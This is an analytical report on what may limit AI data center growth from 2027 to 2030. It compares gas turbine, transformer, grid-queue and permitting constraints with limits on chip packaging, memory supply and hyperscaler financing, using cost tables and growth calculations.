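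Slow expansion limits output, and there is direct evidence that manufacturers have lost sales because of it. Bill Newsom, the chief executive of Mitsubishi Power Americas, told Semafor in 2025 that turbine orders in North and South America had risen fivefold in a year and could have risen sevenfold with enough factory capacity. In June 2026, a Siemens Energy executive still described the market to S&P Global as "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained".

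Renewable Energy Industry, a trade publication, reports that market observers expect turbine production capacity to rise by only 20–25%. But BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook*, which covers 44 assembly plants, finds that announced expansions would raise capacity by more than 50%, to 102 GW a year by 2030. Even at that level, factories would only just meet the demand that Cavada described in 2026. Some of that demand may disappear, though, because buyers tend to reserve more than they need during a shortage.

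The counterargument is that manufacturers' fear of a bust delays expansion but does not prevent it. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity through 2028, according to Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment*, and customers' deposits shift some of the risk away from manufacturers. BloombergNEF warns that scarcity could turn into overcapacity if demand for power weakens.

### Money does little to speed up public processes

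A developer can pay to move up a factory's schedule, but usually not a grid queue. Works in Progress explains that US grid operators study requests in the order they arrive and charge very little for a place. Developers therefore submit speculative requests, sometimes several for the same project. They have withdrawn 72% of all requests made since 2000.

Withdrawals also create more work. When a study shows that a project needs a new line, the operator assumes that line will exist when studying projects later in the queue. If the first project drops out and nobody builds the line, the operator may have to redo the later studies. In one extreme case, a wind farm was already operating when a restudy raised its upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million. These figures come mainly from power plants, but large loads go through a similar process.

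More spending can even slow approvals, because it brings more applications and more opposition, both of which the IEA reports. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) finds that many jurisdictions worldwide already have a moratorium, a temporary freeze on approving new data centers.

Public processes create both lead times and throughput limits. A year-long hearing schedule is a lead time, so developers can allow for it by applying sooner. The number of studies a grid operator's engineers can finish in a year is a throughput limit, and a moratorium reduces a county's throughput to zero.

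However, governments can sometimes change a rule faster than a company can build a factory. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue. Texas already lets power plants connect before grid upgrades are complete if they agree to cut output when the grid is congested. Anthropic argued that the US executive branch could carry out the company's proposals without new powers from Congress.

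### The easiest sites go first

Developers start with places that have spare grid capacity and a willing local government. Each new campus uses up some of that capacity, so later ones are more likely to need new transmission lines. New lines in the United States have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, according to Anthropic.

Lead times that keep getting longer reduce the growth rate until they stop lengthening. Suppose developers start twice as much capacity each year as the year before, and each year's projects take three months longer than the previous year's. Projects started 12 months apart then open 15 months apart. The amount of capacity opening doubles every 15 months instead of every 12, which reduces annual growth from 100% to about 74%.

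So far, there is little sign that developers have run out of good sites. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. In 2025, the IEA examined planned data centers location by location and estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the capacity due by 2030. That is a large share, but most of the planned capacity would be unaffected. New transmission lines can also make difficult sites easy to develop.

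### What this view predicts for 2027 to 2030

If physical limits hold compute back, unused chips will pile up because developers can't power buildings fast enough to house them. People who think spending can overcome the limits expect faster building, while those who expect chips or financing to run out first predict that powered buildings will stand empty. The table sets out what each view implies.

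| What to watch | Physical limits | Money finds a way | Chips or financing run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings | Chips wait for powered buildings | Both keep pace | Powered buildings wait for chips or tenants |
| Capacity opened each year | Levels off while budgets keep rising | Rises with budgets | Follows chip output or funding |
| Price of a powered site | Rises relative to chips | Rises, then eases as supply grows | Falls relative to chips, or falls outright |
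| Older chips | Owners remove working chips to free up power | Owners replace them when it pays | Owners keep them running longer |

The IEA's projection gives a rough idea of the size of the slowdown. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew 50% in 2025, and the IEA projects that it will triple from 2025 to 2030, or grow about 25% a year. If chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year, as Dean assumed, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Dean's forecast of 2.2-fold annual growth ends in 2027. If that rate continued to 2030, compute would grow 11-fold over those three years, compared with about fivefold at the slower rate. Physical limits would not explain the whole gap, because the IEA also allows for a shortage of memory chips.

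If physical limits capped how much capacity could be built each year, annual additions would stay level and percentage growth would fall. Gartner's forecast for AI servers shows this pattern through 2027. Their electricity use rises by 80 TWh in 2026 and 83 TWh in 2027, so growth drops from 84% to 48%. If it rose by another 83 TWh in each of the next three years, growth would fall to about 20% by 2030. But Gartner's forecast for all data centers implies larger increases after 2027, averaging at least 166 TWh a year, compared with 137 TWh in 2027. Despite its warnings, Gartner doesn't forecast that construction will level off.

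The slowdown might also be temporary, as the IEA suggests. A first test will come in 2027, when Goldman Sachs expects US developers to add about 36 GW, over four times as much as in 2025. If they open most of it on time, the limits are looser than this view implies. A large shortfall would support this view only if the chips and money for those sites were available.

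## The case that money will find a way around the limits

AI chips cost far more than the equipment that powers and cools them, so a developer can pay double or triple the usual price for a turbine or transformer without adding much to the cost of a project. People who expect the buildout to stay roughly on schedule think these higher prices will attract new suppliers and let developers secure earlier deliveries and outbid other buyers for equipment.

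### Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis

The fullest statement of this view is Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), an essay by Ho, Edelman, You and Denain. They expect power problems in the United States to add "months — but not years" to construction times. Epoch AI argues that the country's power supply and demand have both barely grown in forty years, so the slow growth in supply does not have to mean that the country can no longer build, as many commentators conclude. Inflation-adjusted electricity prices stayed roughly level for twenty years, which suggests that buyers weren't competing for scarce power.

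Epoch AI then makes the aggressive assumption that American AI data centers will need 100 GW by 2030, and looks for that power in three main places:

- **Gas:** GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, two of the three largest turbine makers, plan to produce over 200 GW of turbines between them by 2030.
- **Solar:** Five more years of installations at the 2024 rate would add 200 GW. Epoch AI counts a fifth of this, or 40 GW, as usable by data centers.
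- **Demand response:** Data centers could cut their power use when the grid is under most strain. Epoch AI cites a study which found that a cut of just 0.25% over the year would free up about 76 GW.

The gas figure should be reduced substantially because it covers all the turbines that the two companies sell worldwide. The United States provided 20–40% of the large manufacturers' revenue. If it received the same share of the turbines, it would get 40–80 GW. Epoch AI would count about 80% of that, or 32–64 GW, as dependable at peak demand, and other American customers want those turbines too. However, the US share has probably risen, because S&P Global reports that manufacturers booked 51 GW of heavy-duty turbine orders in the US boom of 2025, compared with a long-run average below 10 GW a year.

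With the discount, the three sources still add up to about 150–180 GW. But 76 GW of that depends on demand response, which Epoch AI acknowledges is untested at that scale. Spare generating capacity is also of little use to a campus that has no power line to it.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reach a similar conclusion by following individual projects. They argue that hyperscalers and other experienced developers work around shortages, while delays mostly affect newcomers and speculative projects. Over six months, their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for sites that developers build for tenants.

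SemiAnalysis sells its data to technology companies, equipment makers and investors, many of whom gain if the buildout goes well. Those clients also need accurate forecasts, and the firm has publicized several delays. But it keeps part of its method secret, so outsiders can't fully check its figures. A stable forecast for 2026 is also weak evidence about 2030. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, another SemiAnalysis report (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), points out that the large data centers that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush.

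### What power costs next to chips

Epoch AI argued in 2024 that power plants cost little compared with the chips they supply. An H100 chip cost about $30,000, or roughly $17,000 per kilowatt of power it needed. A gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture, which is 5–15% of the chip's cost. Even with carbon capture, building and running the plant would add about $6,000 per chip, or 20%.

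Epoch AI expected this share to reach 40% by 2030. It assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every two years, but computing power per watt only every three. Over six years, a dollar would then buy eight times as much computing power, which would need twice as much electricity. So far this hasn't happened. In its current methodology, Epoch AI describes the cost of AI chips per watt as almost flat over time.

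The table updates the comparison, allowing 2 kW of generators for each kilowatt of IT power to cover cooling and spare units. That is somewhat generous, since one 1.4 GW campus in Texas will have 2.3 GW of generators, or about 1.6 kW per kilowatt. The generator prices come from Pandey and colleagues and include installation.

| Item | Cost per kilowatt of IT power |
|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26,000 |
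| Building, land and utility works | $12,000 |
| Gas turbines or engines, at $1,500–2,000 per kW | $3,000–4,000 |
| Fuel cells, at $3,000–4,000 per kW | $6,000–8,000 |

Turbines or engines would add 8–11% to the data center's cost of $38,000 per kilowatt. If their price doubled, the developer would pay another 8–11% of that cost. Larger plants cost about the same. According to BloombergNEF figures reported by EnergyNow (2026), the average combined-cycle plant, which uses its exhaust heat to generate extra power, cost $2,157 per kilowatt in 2025.

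The turbine itself is a small part of that. Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* forecasts that turbines will cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, nearly three times the 2019 price. Doubling that price would add $1,200 per kilowatt of IT power, or about 3% of the cost of the data center. Transformers and cooling are also small parts, at about 5% and 4% of a data center's cost, according to figures from the brokerage Bernstein in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

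Electricity is also a small part of the running cost. Epoch AI models a grid-powered data center that costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of IT power, including the cost of its servers spread over their lifetime. It assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kWh, 71% utilization and 14% extra for cooling and other overhead:

1,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 71% × 1.14 × $0.0834 ≈ $590,000 a year

Electricity is 7% of the total annual cost, so tripling its price would raise that cost by only 14%. Servers and networking cost $26 million per megawatt, which comes to $6.2 million a year at the model's annual charge of 24%, about ten times the cost of electricity. The 2025 essay gives the same ratio for chips and power.

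Waiting can cost more than buying gas turbines. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud earns $10–12 million a year per megawatt, so opening a 200 MW site six months early would bring in $1–1.2 billion. Based on the table's figures, gas turbines for the site would cost at most $800 million.

However, revenue overstates the benefit of opening early if the developer can postpone buying the chips. After subtracting Epoch's $8.5 million annual cost, the developer earns $1.5–3.5 million per megawatt a year, or $150–350 million for 200 MW over six months. At that rate, the $800 million plant pays for itself if it brings the opening forward by one to three years, not counting its later value as backup. It would be worth buying to avoid a four-year wait for the grid, but probably not a six-month one. If the chips are already sitting idle, the loss from waiting is much closer to the full revenue.

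### Ways to avoid the wait

Ordering equipment early is fairly safe for a company planning dozens of buildings, because it can send a standard transformer to whichever site is ready first. A developer with a single site risks paying for equipment it can't use.

Prepayment also favors large buyers. A 500 MW campus might need 750 MW of generators, which would cost $1.5 billion at $2,000 per kilowatt. The usual deposit of 10–15% would be $150–225 million, or 1–1.5% of the cost of the campus. A hyperscaler can pay that years before the site earns anything.

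Buyers are now paying deposits on gas turbines years in advance. In July 2026, GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By October, it had sold slots for 2032 (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*). These deposits raise total output only if they lead manufacturers to expand.

Buying from Chinese manufacturers increases the supply available in the United States. Knuhtsen and colleagues believe that xAI uses transformers and breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan, and report that other American buyers order directly or through brokers. Few buyers admit this publicly, so it is hard to tell how much equipment they buy this way.

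High prices have also attracted new suppliers. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US turbine market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Boom Supersonic, which is developing passenger jets, has a contract to supply 1.2 GW of turbines to the data center developer Crusoe. In all, Pandey and colleagues count 12 suppliers that each have more than 400 MW of orders from US data centers for on-site gas power.

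Prefabrication saves skilled labor because a factory assembles electrical or cooling equipment into modules before delivery. But one late part can still delay a module, and late deliveries held up even the heavily prefabricated Nebius building in New Jersey.

Large developers also hold land in several places, so they can move if a county refuses a permit or a utility quotes a long wait. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe developers withdrawing proposals before a vote, because other counties could cite a public rejection. xAI chose a site at the border of Tennessee and Mississippi. When Tennessee couldn't issue permits in time, Mississippi allowed a gigawatt-scale power plant.

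Companies can sometimes use money to win a community's support as well. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year.

### Outbidding other buyers

How far AI companies can grow by outbidding other buyers depends on their current share of output. Suppose factories ship 65 GW of turbines a year, the middle of Wood Mackenzie's estimate of world capacity, and AI takes 20% of them, or 13 GW. AI's annual purchases could then grow fivefold before they reached the cap. In general, the largest possible increase is 1 divided by AI's current share:

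| AI's share of output | Largest possible increase | Time to reach the cap if AI's purchases double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 4.3 years |
| 20% | 5-fold | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 2-fold | 1 year |
| 65% | 1.5-fold | 7 months |

AI companies have enough money to reach the cap. At $600 per kilowatt, all the turbines made in a year would cost about $39 billion. The largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion in 2026, mainly on data centers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank.

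It is less clear how much more of the turbine supply AI could buy. Ehsan reports that about 20% of GE Vernova's gas customers are buying for data centers, while data centers made up 65% of recent orders at Siemens Energy. GE Vernova's figure seems to count customers instead of gigawatts. Some of its other customers are utilities that need turbines partly to serve data centers, and AI would gain little by outbidding them. AI's share of the turbine supply could therefore probably grow less than fivefold.

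Outbidding also works slowly when factories have already sold their output. GE Vernova has 122 GW under contract, including slot reservations, and shipped 5 GW in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, the contracts cover about six years of production. A company that wants a turbine in 2028 may have to persuade another customer to give up its place in the queue, buy a used turbine or rent one. xAI has rented turbines and had an overseas gas plant taken apart and imported.

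Utilities are among the buyers who lose out, and they pass their costs on to households. The average US gas plant cost 66% more per kilowatt in 2025 than in 2023, which would add roughly $430 million to the price of a 500 MW plant. EnergyNow reports growing customer and political concern about power bills. Technology companies have pledged to pay for their own power, but those pledges don't cover the higher prices other buyers pay because AI companies are competing for the same turbines. Analysts quoted in E&E News' *Gas turbine costs to spike 195% from data center boom* warn that turbine prices could still raise bills.

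A government could respond by restricting data centers or by helping them. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) considers a national AI project whose orders would take priority under the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the government put its own needs ahead of other customers'. The project would then displace other buyers without outbidding them.

### What money has not sped up

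Higher spending has not yet shortened the wait for gas plants. Marshall (2026), in *Cost of building US gas plants spikes 66%, report says*, reports that bringing a gas plant online took 23% longer in 2025 than in 2023, despite the much higher price. Planned gas capacity kept growing over the same period, so Epoch AI seems right that high prices don't deter buyers. It may be too early to see the effect of higher spending on supply, since factories expand slowly.

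Some shortages are several steps up the supply chain from the developer. Knuhtsen and colleagues report lead times of three to five years for certain bushings, insulated connectors for the device that adjusts a large transformer's voltage. Four Western companies make most turbine blades and vanes outside Asia, and they also make parts for jet engines. These companies are much smaller than the turbine makers and would suffer most if they expanded and the AI boom then ended. A hyperscaler does not remove that risk for them by paying GE Vernova more.

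Money did even less to speed up the gas pipeline for Oracle's campus in New Mexico. The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and the pipeline company told federal regulators that it had no viable alternative route. In June 2026, Oracle still expected to deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Waiting until 2029 for power would delay it by years, though Oracle may be able to use the chips elsewhere.

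In 2024, Epoch AI doubted that even heavy spending could speed up transmission lines, grid connections and transformers. It was more optimistic in its 2025 essay, mainly because it expected developers to avoid these delays through on-site generation and demand response. But in *Out of Thin Air*, the Hyperdimensional essay that Epoch AI cites on demand response, the policy writer Dean Ball describes transmission lines, transformers and gas turbines as "badly supply constrained". He doesn't expect these shortages to end completely in the next few years.

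The largest AI sites show little sign of a slowdown so far. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But these sites belong to the richest buyers, who would be the last to run short of equipment. To keep outbidding others, they must also keep spending, and Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending at five of the largest companies would soon exceed the cash from their operations.

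## The case that chips or financing will run out first

A shortage of transformers or permits lowers total compute only if chips and money are available for the data centers it blocks. The third view is that chips or money will run out first. Forecasts that start from chip supply, such as Dean's and Europe 2031, assume this from the outset. An article in The Information about a panel discussion describes "capital—not compute" as the main bottleneck. The panelists were executives at Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies much smaller than Microsoft or Google, so they may have been describing their own difficulties more than the industry's.

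### Why the slowest-growing input hides the others

Suppose there are enough new chips this year to fill 20 GW of data centers, and enough new powered sites to hold them. After that, chip output grows 30% a year and the supply of sites grows 50%.

| Year | Chips available for | Sites available for | Capacity opened | Share of sites not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 GW | 20 GW | 20 GW | 0% |
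| 2 | 26 GW | 30 GW | 26 GW | 13% |
| 3 | 34 GW | 45 GW | 34 GW | 25% |
| 4 | 44 GW | 68 GW | 44 GW | 35% |

By the fourth year, a third of the sites could open late without changing total compute, because their chips would go to other sites. The delays would still cost individual developers a lot of money. But a forecaster who modelled only chips, and left out transformers, water and permits, would be right about the total every year.

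This works only while chips remain the scarcer input. If growth in chip output rose to 60% a year, sites would become the limit. Past growth can't show how close that point is, because 26 GW would have opened in year 2 whether there were sites for 27 GW or 50 GW.

### Chip production

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes processors for Nvidia and AMD on silicon wafers. It also does much of the advanced packaging that joins these processors to their memory, using a process called CoWoS.

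TSMC will be able to package an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and plans to reach 260,000 by 2028, according to *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese news report. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market rumors of at least 200,000 for 2027. These figures imply growth of about 54% in 2027 and 30% in 2028.

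Dean expected packaging capacity to double every year. With the lower growth rates and Dean's other assumptions, the compute that factories produce each year would grow about 1.7-fold in 2027 and 1.5-fold in 2028, instead of 2.2-fold. The figures are unofficial and cover only TSMC, while some customers are turning to other packaging companies. But wafer counts may also overstate growth. HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), a Hungarian news item, explains that larger chips with more memory take longer to package, and that new packaging plants take three years to reach full output, although the machines arrive in six to eight months.

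Growth in wafer production is harder to measure. In October 2026, TSMC said its annual capacity for 2-nanometer chips, its newest generation, would more than double in 2027, according to *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of its earnings call (张, 2026). But 2-nanometer chips brought in only 8% of wafer revenue that quarter, against 33% for 3-nanometer chips. TSMC plans to start production at two new 3-nanometer plants in 2027 and two more in 2028, but gave no growth rate for them. Its total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, a Korean account of the call (박, 2026).

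AI companies can't gain much more by outbidding phone makers. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already accounts for 68% of TSMC's revenue, and smartphones for 21%. Even if AI chips took the entire smartphone share, high-performance computing revenue would grow by less than a third.

Memory may be the scarcest part. SK Hynix, a leading manufacturer, says it has effectively sold all the memory it can make through 2029, and that customers want more than twice what it can supply. These statements come from 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call. SK Hynix also gave three forecasts for 2027:

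- The power capacity that cloud companies have secured will grow by more than 100%.
- Their capital spending will grow by more than 60%.
- The market for DRAM, the type of memory used in both AI chips and ordinary computers, will grow by around 25%.

These figures support the third view better than any other evidence from late 2026, because one company compares all three inputs for the same year. But SK Hynix benefits when customers fear a shortage, and secured power is not yet energized capacity. AI companies can also buy memory that would otherwise go to other customers, and TSMC said that rising component prices were already hurting sales of consumer devices.

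Samsung, SK Hynix's main rival, has also sold all of its high-bandwidth memory for 2027 and expects tight supply in 2028 (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

Chip designers can get around part of the shortage by using less memory in each chip. SK Hynix confirmed that some customers were moving from stacks of 12 memory layers to stacks of eight to build more AI chips from a limited supply. The same number of layers makes 50% more eight-layer stacks than 12-layer ones. The number of AI chips can therefore grow faster than memory output, though each chip may have less memory than its designers wanted.

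Memory makers are as wary of overbuilding as turbine makers are. SK Hynix is bringing forward construction of its factory buildings but will install equipment in stages as demand develops (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). The company isn't short of money. Its third-quarter operating margin was 80%, and it plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for 2026.

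### Financing

Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow is growing about 23%. Epoch AI fitted these trends to company filings through the first quarter of 2026 and found that the companies' combined capital spending would exceed their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash flow, and Amazon's was about to. On the same trends, Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. The combined date could shift by about a quarter either way, depending on which years Epoch AI included.

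All five companies are profitable and can borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), they issued $136 billion of debt in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, and their borrowing costs are rising. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

If outside funding stopped, spending could grow only as fast as cash flow, or about 1.23-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold now. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the compute these companies buy each year would grow about 1.6-fold (1.23 × 1.3) instead of 2.2-fold (1.7 × 1.3). That would slow growth about as much as the planned packaging rates do.

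Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tests whether investors will lend to a company with a short financial record. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to spend $50 billion on data centers, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI could trace nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan.

The first part is $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. Investors lend the money to a company set up for this one deal. It buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. The chips serve as collateral. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of TPU systems, promises to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of this protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and gets repaid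 last.

The second part is about $15.2 billion for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. The data center company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier AI compute. Lenders arranged much of the debt for this compute before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, and some accepted the risk without a guarantee. But most of the money depended on Google or Broadcom, and Google's parent company is close to spending more than its operations bring in. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW in a similar way through 2028. At up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt, the chips for 20 GW could cost $690 billion, about five times what the five largest cloud companies borrowed in 2025.

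The case study also came out before AI shares fell in the autumn. TSMC's shares dropped on October 15, the day it announced strong results (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*). Shares in Samsung, SK Hynix and other Asian technology companies also fell sharply that day. 박 attributes the sell-off to doubts about the funding and returns of AI spending, rising interest rates, and calls to slow AI development.

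Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. SK Hynix has already stopped considering a stock market listing for Solidigm, its storage subsidiary, citing volatile markets and falling chip shares. Orders for 2027 show less sign of an effect. Samsung and SK Hynix have already agreed their high-bandwidth memory sales for that year, and SK Hynix's long-term contracts require deposits. A financing squeeze that began now would therefore probably reduce compute more in 2028 and later than in 2027.

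If AI spending keeps growing at its current rate, it would be hard to finance by 2030. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Another four years of 70% annual growth would take it to over $8 trillion, or about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks spending could feasibly more than double every year from 2027 only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. A lack of money is therefore a weak explanation for a slowdown in 2027, but a much better one for a slowdown by 2030.

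### Chips without powered buildings

The best-known evidence against the third view is Nadella's remark, in a podcast interview in autumn 2025, that Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in. In April 2026, Tech Brew (2026) quoted an unnamed cloud company's chief executive saying the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for". This is weaker evidence, because a company can reserve power long before its chips arrive.

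Individual sites have run into limits. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said OpenAI's campus in Abilene could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but the grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready, according to The Information. OpenAI responded by looking for sites in other states. If it finds them, the limit at Abilene changes where the chips go and perhaps when they start running, but has little effect on the total number of chips.

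More recent evidence suggests that the problem Nadella described has eased. TSMC sent its own teams to check construction and power at US data centers, and reported in October 2026 that the findings were good and cloud companies were well prepared. It also said that demand for its chips exceeded supply even after it allowed for power, construction and its customers' finances. TSMC has good reason to check carefully, since a mistake would leave it with idle factories. However, it was also trying to reassure investors during a sell-off, and it didn't publish the teams' findings. In June, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, had still listed power among the bottlenecks (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*).

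Accounts of the October call differ on the supply outlook. 박 reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027, while *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) quotes Wei as saying he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

TSMC's checks also mean that chip supply partly depends on sites. If its teams had found half-built data centers without power, TSMC would presumably have planned fewer factories. A few years later, chips would look like the limit, even though TSMC had built fewer factories because of a shortage of sites.

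### Idle chips or empty buildings

Idle chips would suggest that sites are the limit, while empty buildings with power would suggest that the limit is chips or money. Chip rental prices help to distinguish a chip shortage, which would raise them, from a shortage of money, which would probably lower them. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen about 30% that year, which suggests that compute was scarce and buyers still had money.

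Counting unused chips is less straightforward than it sounds, because some are always in transit or awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12–16 million were running. It did not observe the missing 4–8 million in warehouses. It assumed that chips take three to six months to go from sale to operation. When the total sold triples every year, as it did in 2025, delays of that length are enough to leave 24–42% of all chips uninstalled, even if every building is ready on time:

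share not yet running = 1 − 3^(−delay in years)

The delay before chips are used is therefore a better measure than the number of unused chips. At CoreWeave, the time from delivery to earning revenue fell from about three months in May 2025 to a few weeks by late 2025, so at least one large buyer had buildings ready in the autumn when Microsoft did not.

A few empty buildings may be deliberate spare capacity rather than a sign of a chip shortage. Servers and networking cost about twice as much as the site that houses them, and chips become outdated much faster than buildings, so a sensible developer would rather have an empty building than unused chips. A chip shortage is a more likely cause if buildings with working power and cooling stay empty for longer each quarter while rental prices keep rising. If the delay between delivering chips and switching them on keeps growing, sites are the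 more likely limit.

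## Whether transformer and switchgear factories can keep up

A data center needs transformers and switchgear whether it buys power from the grid or makes its own. Average waits for transformers rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*.

### Where the equipment sits in a data center

A grid-connected 500 MW campus draws power from a high-voltage line. Power transformers in its substation lower the voltage for distribution around the site. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses 34.5 kilovolts (kV) for this site network. Smaller transformers at the data halls then lower the voltage to 480 volts. Each voltage level has its own switchgear.

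On-site generation still requires transformers. The gas generators in the same study produce power at 13–19 kV, so the campus needs transformers to raise the voltage to 34.5 kV and others to lower it again at the halls.

Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are roughly equal to megawatts for a data center. The campus would need four 160 MVA main transformers to carry its full load, and probably a fifth as a spare. It would also need about 250 small transformers if each served a 2 MW block of servers.

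### How a large transformer is made

A large power transformer can be the size of a two-story house and weigh 400 tons, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). Its core is a stack of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, a silicon steel whose aligned crystals make it easy to magnetize in one direction. Workers wind insulated copper into coils, fit the coils over the core, dry the assembly in an oven and seal it in a tank, usually filled with oil. They add bushings, which carry current through the tank wall, and often a tap changer, which adjusts the voltage. Engineers then test the unit at voltages above its normal operating level.

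Few of these steps suit an assembly line. Utilities specify their own sizes and voltages, and RMI counts more than 80,000 types of transformer. Manufacturers told RMI that a shortage of skilled workers is one of the largest obstacles to expansion.

Only a few companies make some of the parts. The three-to-five-year waits that Knuhtsen and colleagues report are quotes for bushings for Reinhausen's tap changers, and one missing bushing can hold up a whole transformer. In September 2026, *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reported a two-year wait for bushings in an interview with the head of Trench, another supplier. The longer quote probably applies to certain large units or to buyers without a standing order, since many transformers arrive in less than three years.

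Factory capacity seems to have limited transformer supply more than grain-oriented steel did. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* reports that the steel's price had fallen 60–70%, yet transformers stayed expensive. Schwartz, in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, found in 2024 that manufacturers' margins on power transformers had quadrupled since 2020. Alimento (2026), in *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain*, still calls the steel one of the chief bottlenecks. The United States has only one producer, Cleveland-Cliffs, and relying on it is risky if trade barriers cut off foreign steel.

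### Whether the waits are still growing

Many 2026 articles on transformer waits repeat figures from a Wood Mackenzie survey from the second quarter of 2025. The average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to transmission voltage, according to POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Schwartz put the average for both types at about 150 weeks in 2024, so the rise seems to have stopped by 2025. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* also reports that step-up waits fell slightly that quarter.

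The longest waits have not changed much either. In 2024, POWER Magazine reported waits of 120 to 210 weeks, or up to four years, for large transformers. In May 2026, PwC analysts cited by pv magazine still put the longest waits at four years. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June that waits for electrical equipment had "stabilized somewhat" over the past year, although GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric had sold three to four years of output on their main product lines.

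Some newer figures are less alarming than they sound. Alimento reports that some utilities order transformers five years in advance, but a cautious utility may order well before it has to. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, November 2026) reported that waits had quadrupled in four years to more than two years. That figure appears to come from *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026), which took a similar figure from earlier work, so it is weak evidence about waits in late 2026.

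Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, denies that there is a shortage. He told POWER Magazine that he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings, and he blames longer waits on utilities' lists of approved suppliers. Tarver profits from these sales, and his estimate excludes design time. But if he is even partly right, data center developers have an advantage over utilities, because they can choose suppliers more freely for their own substations.

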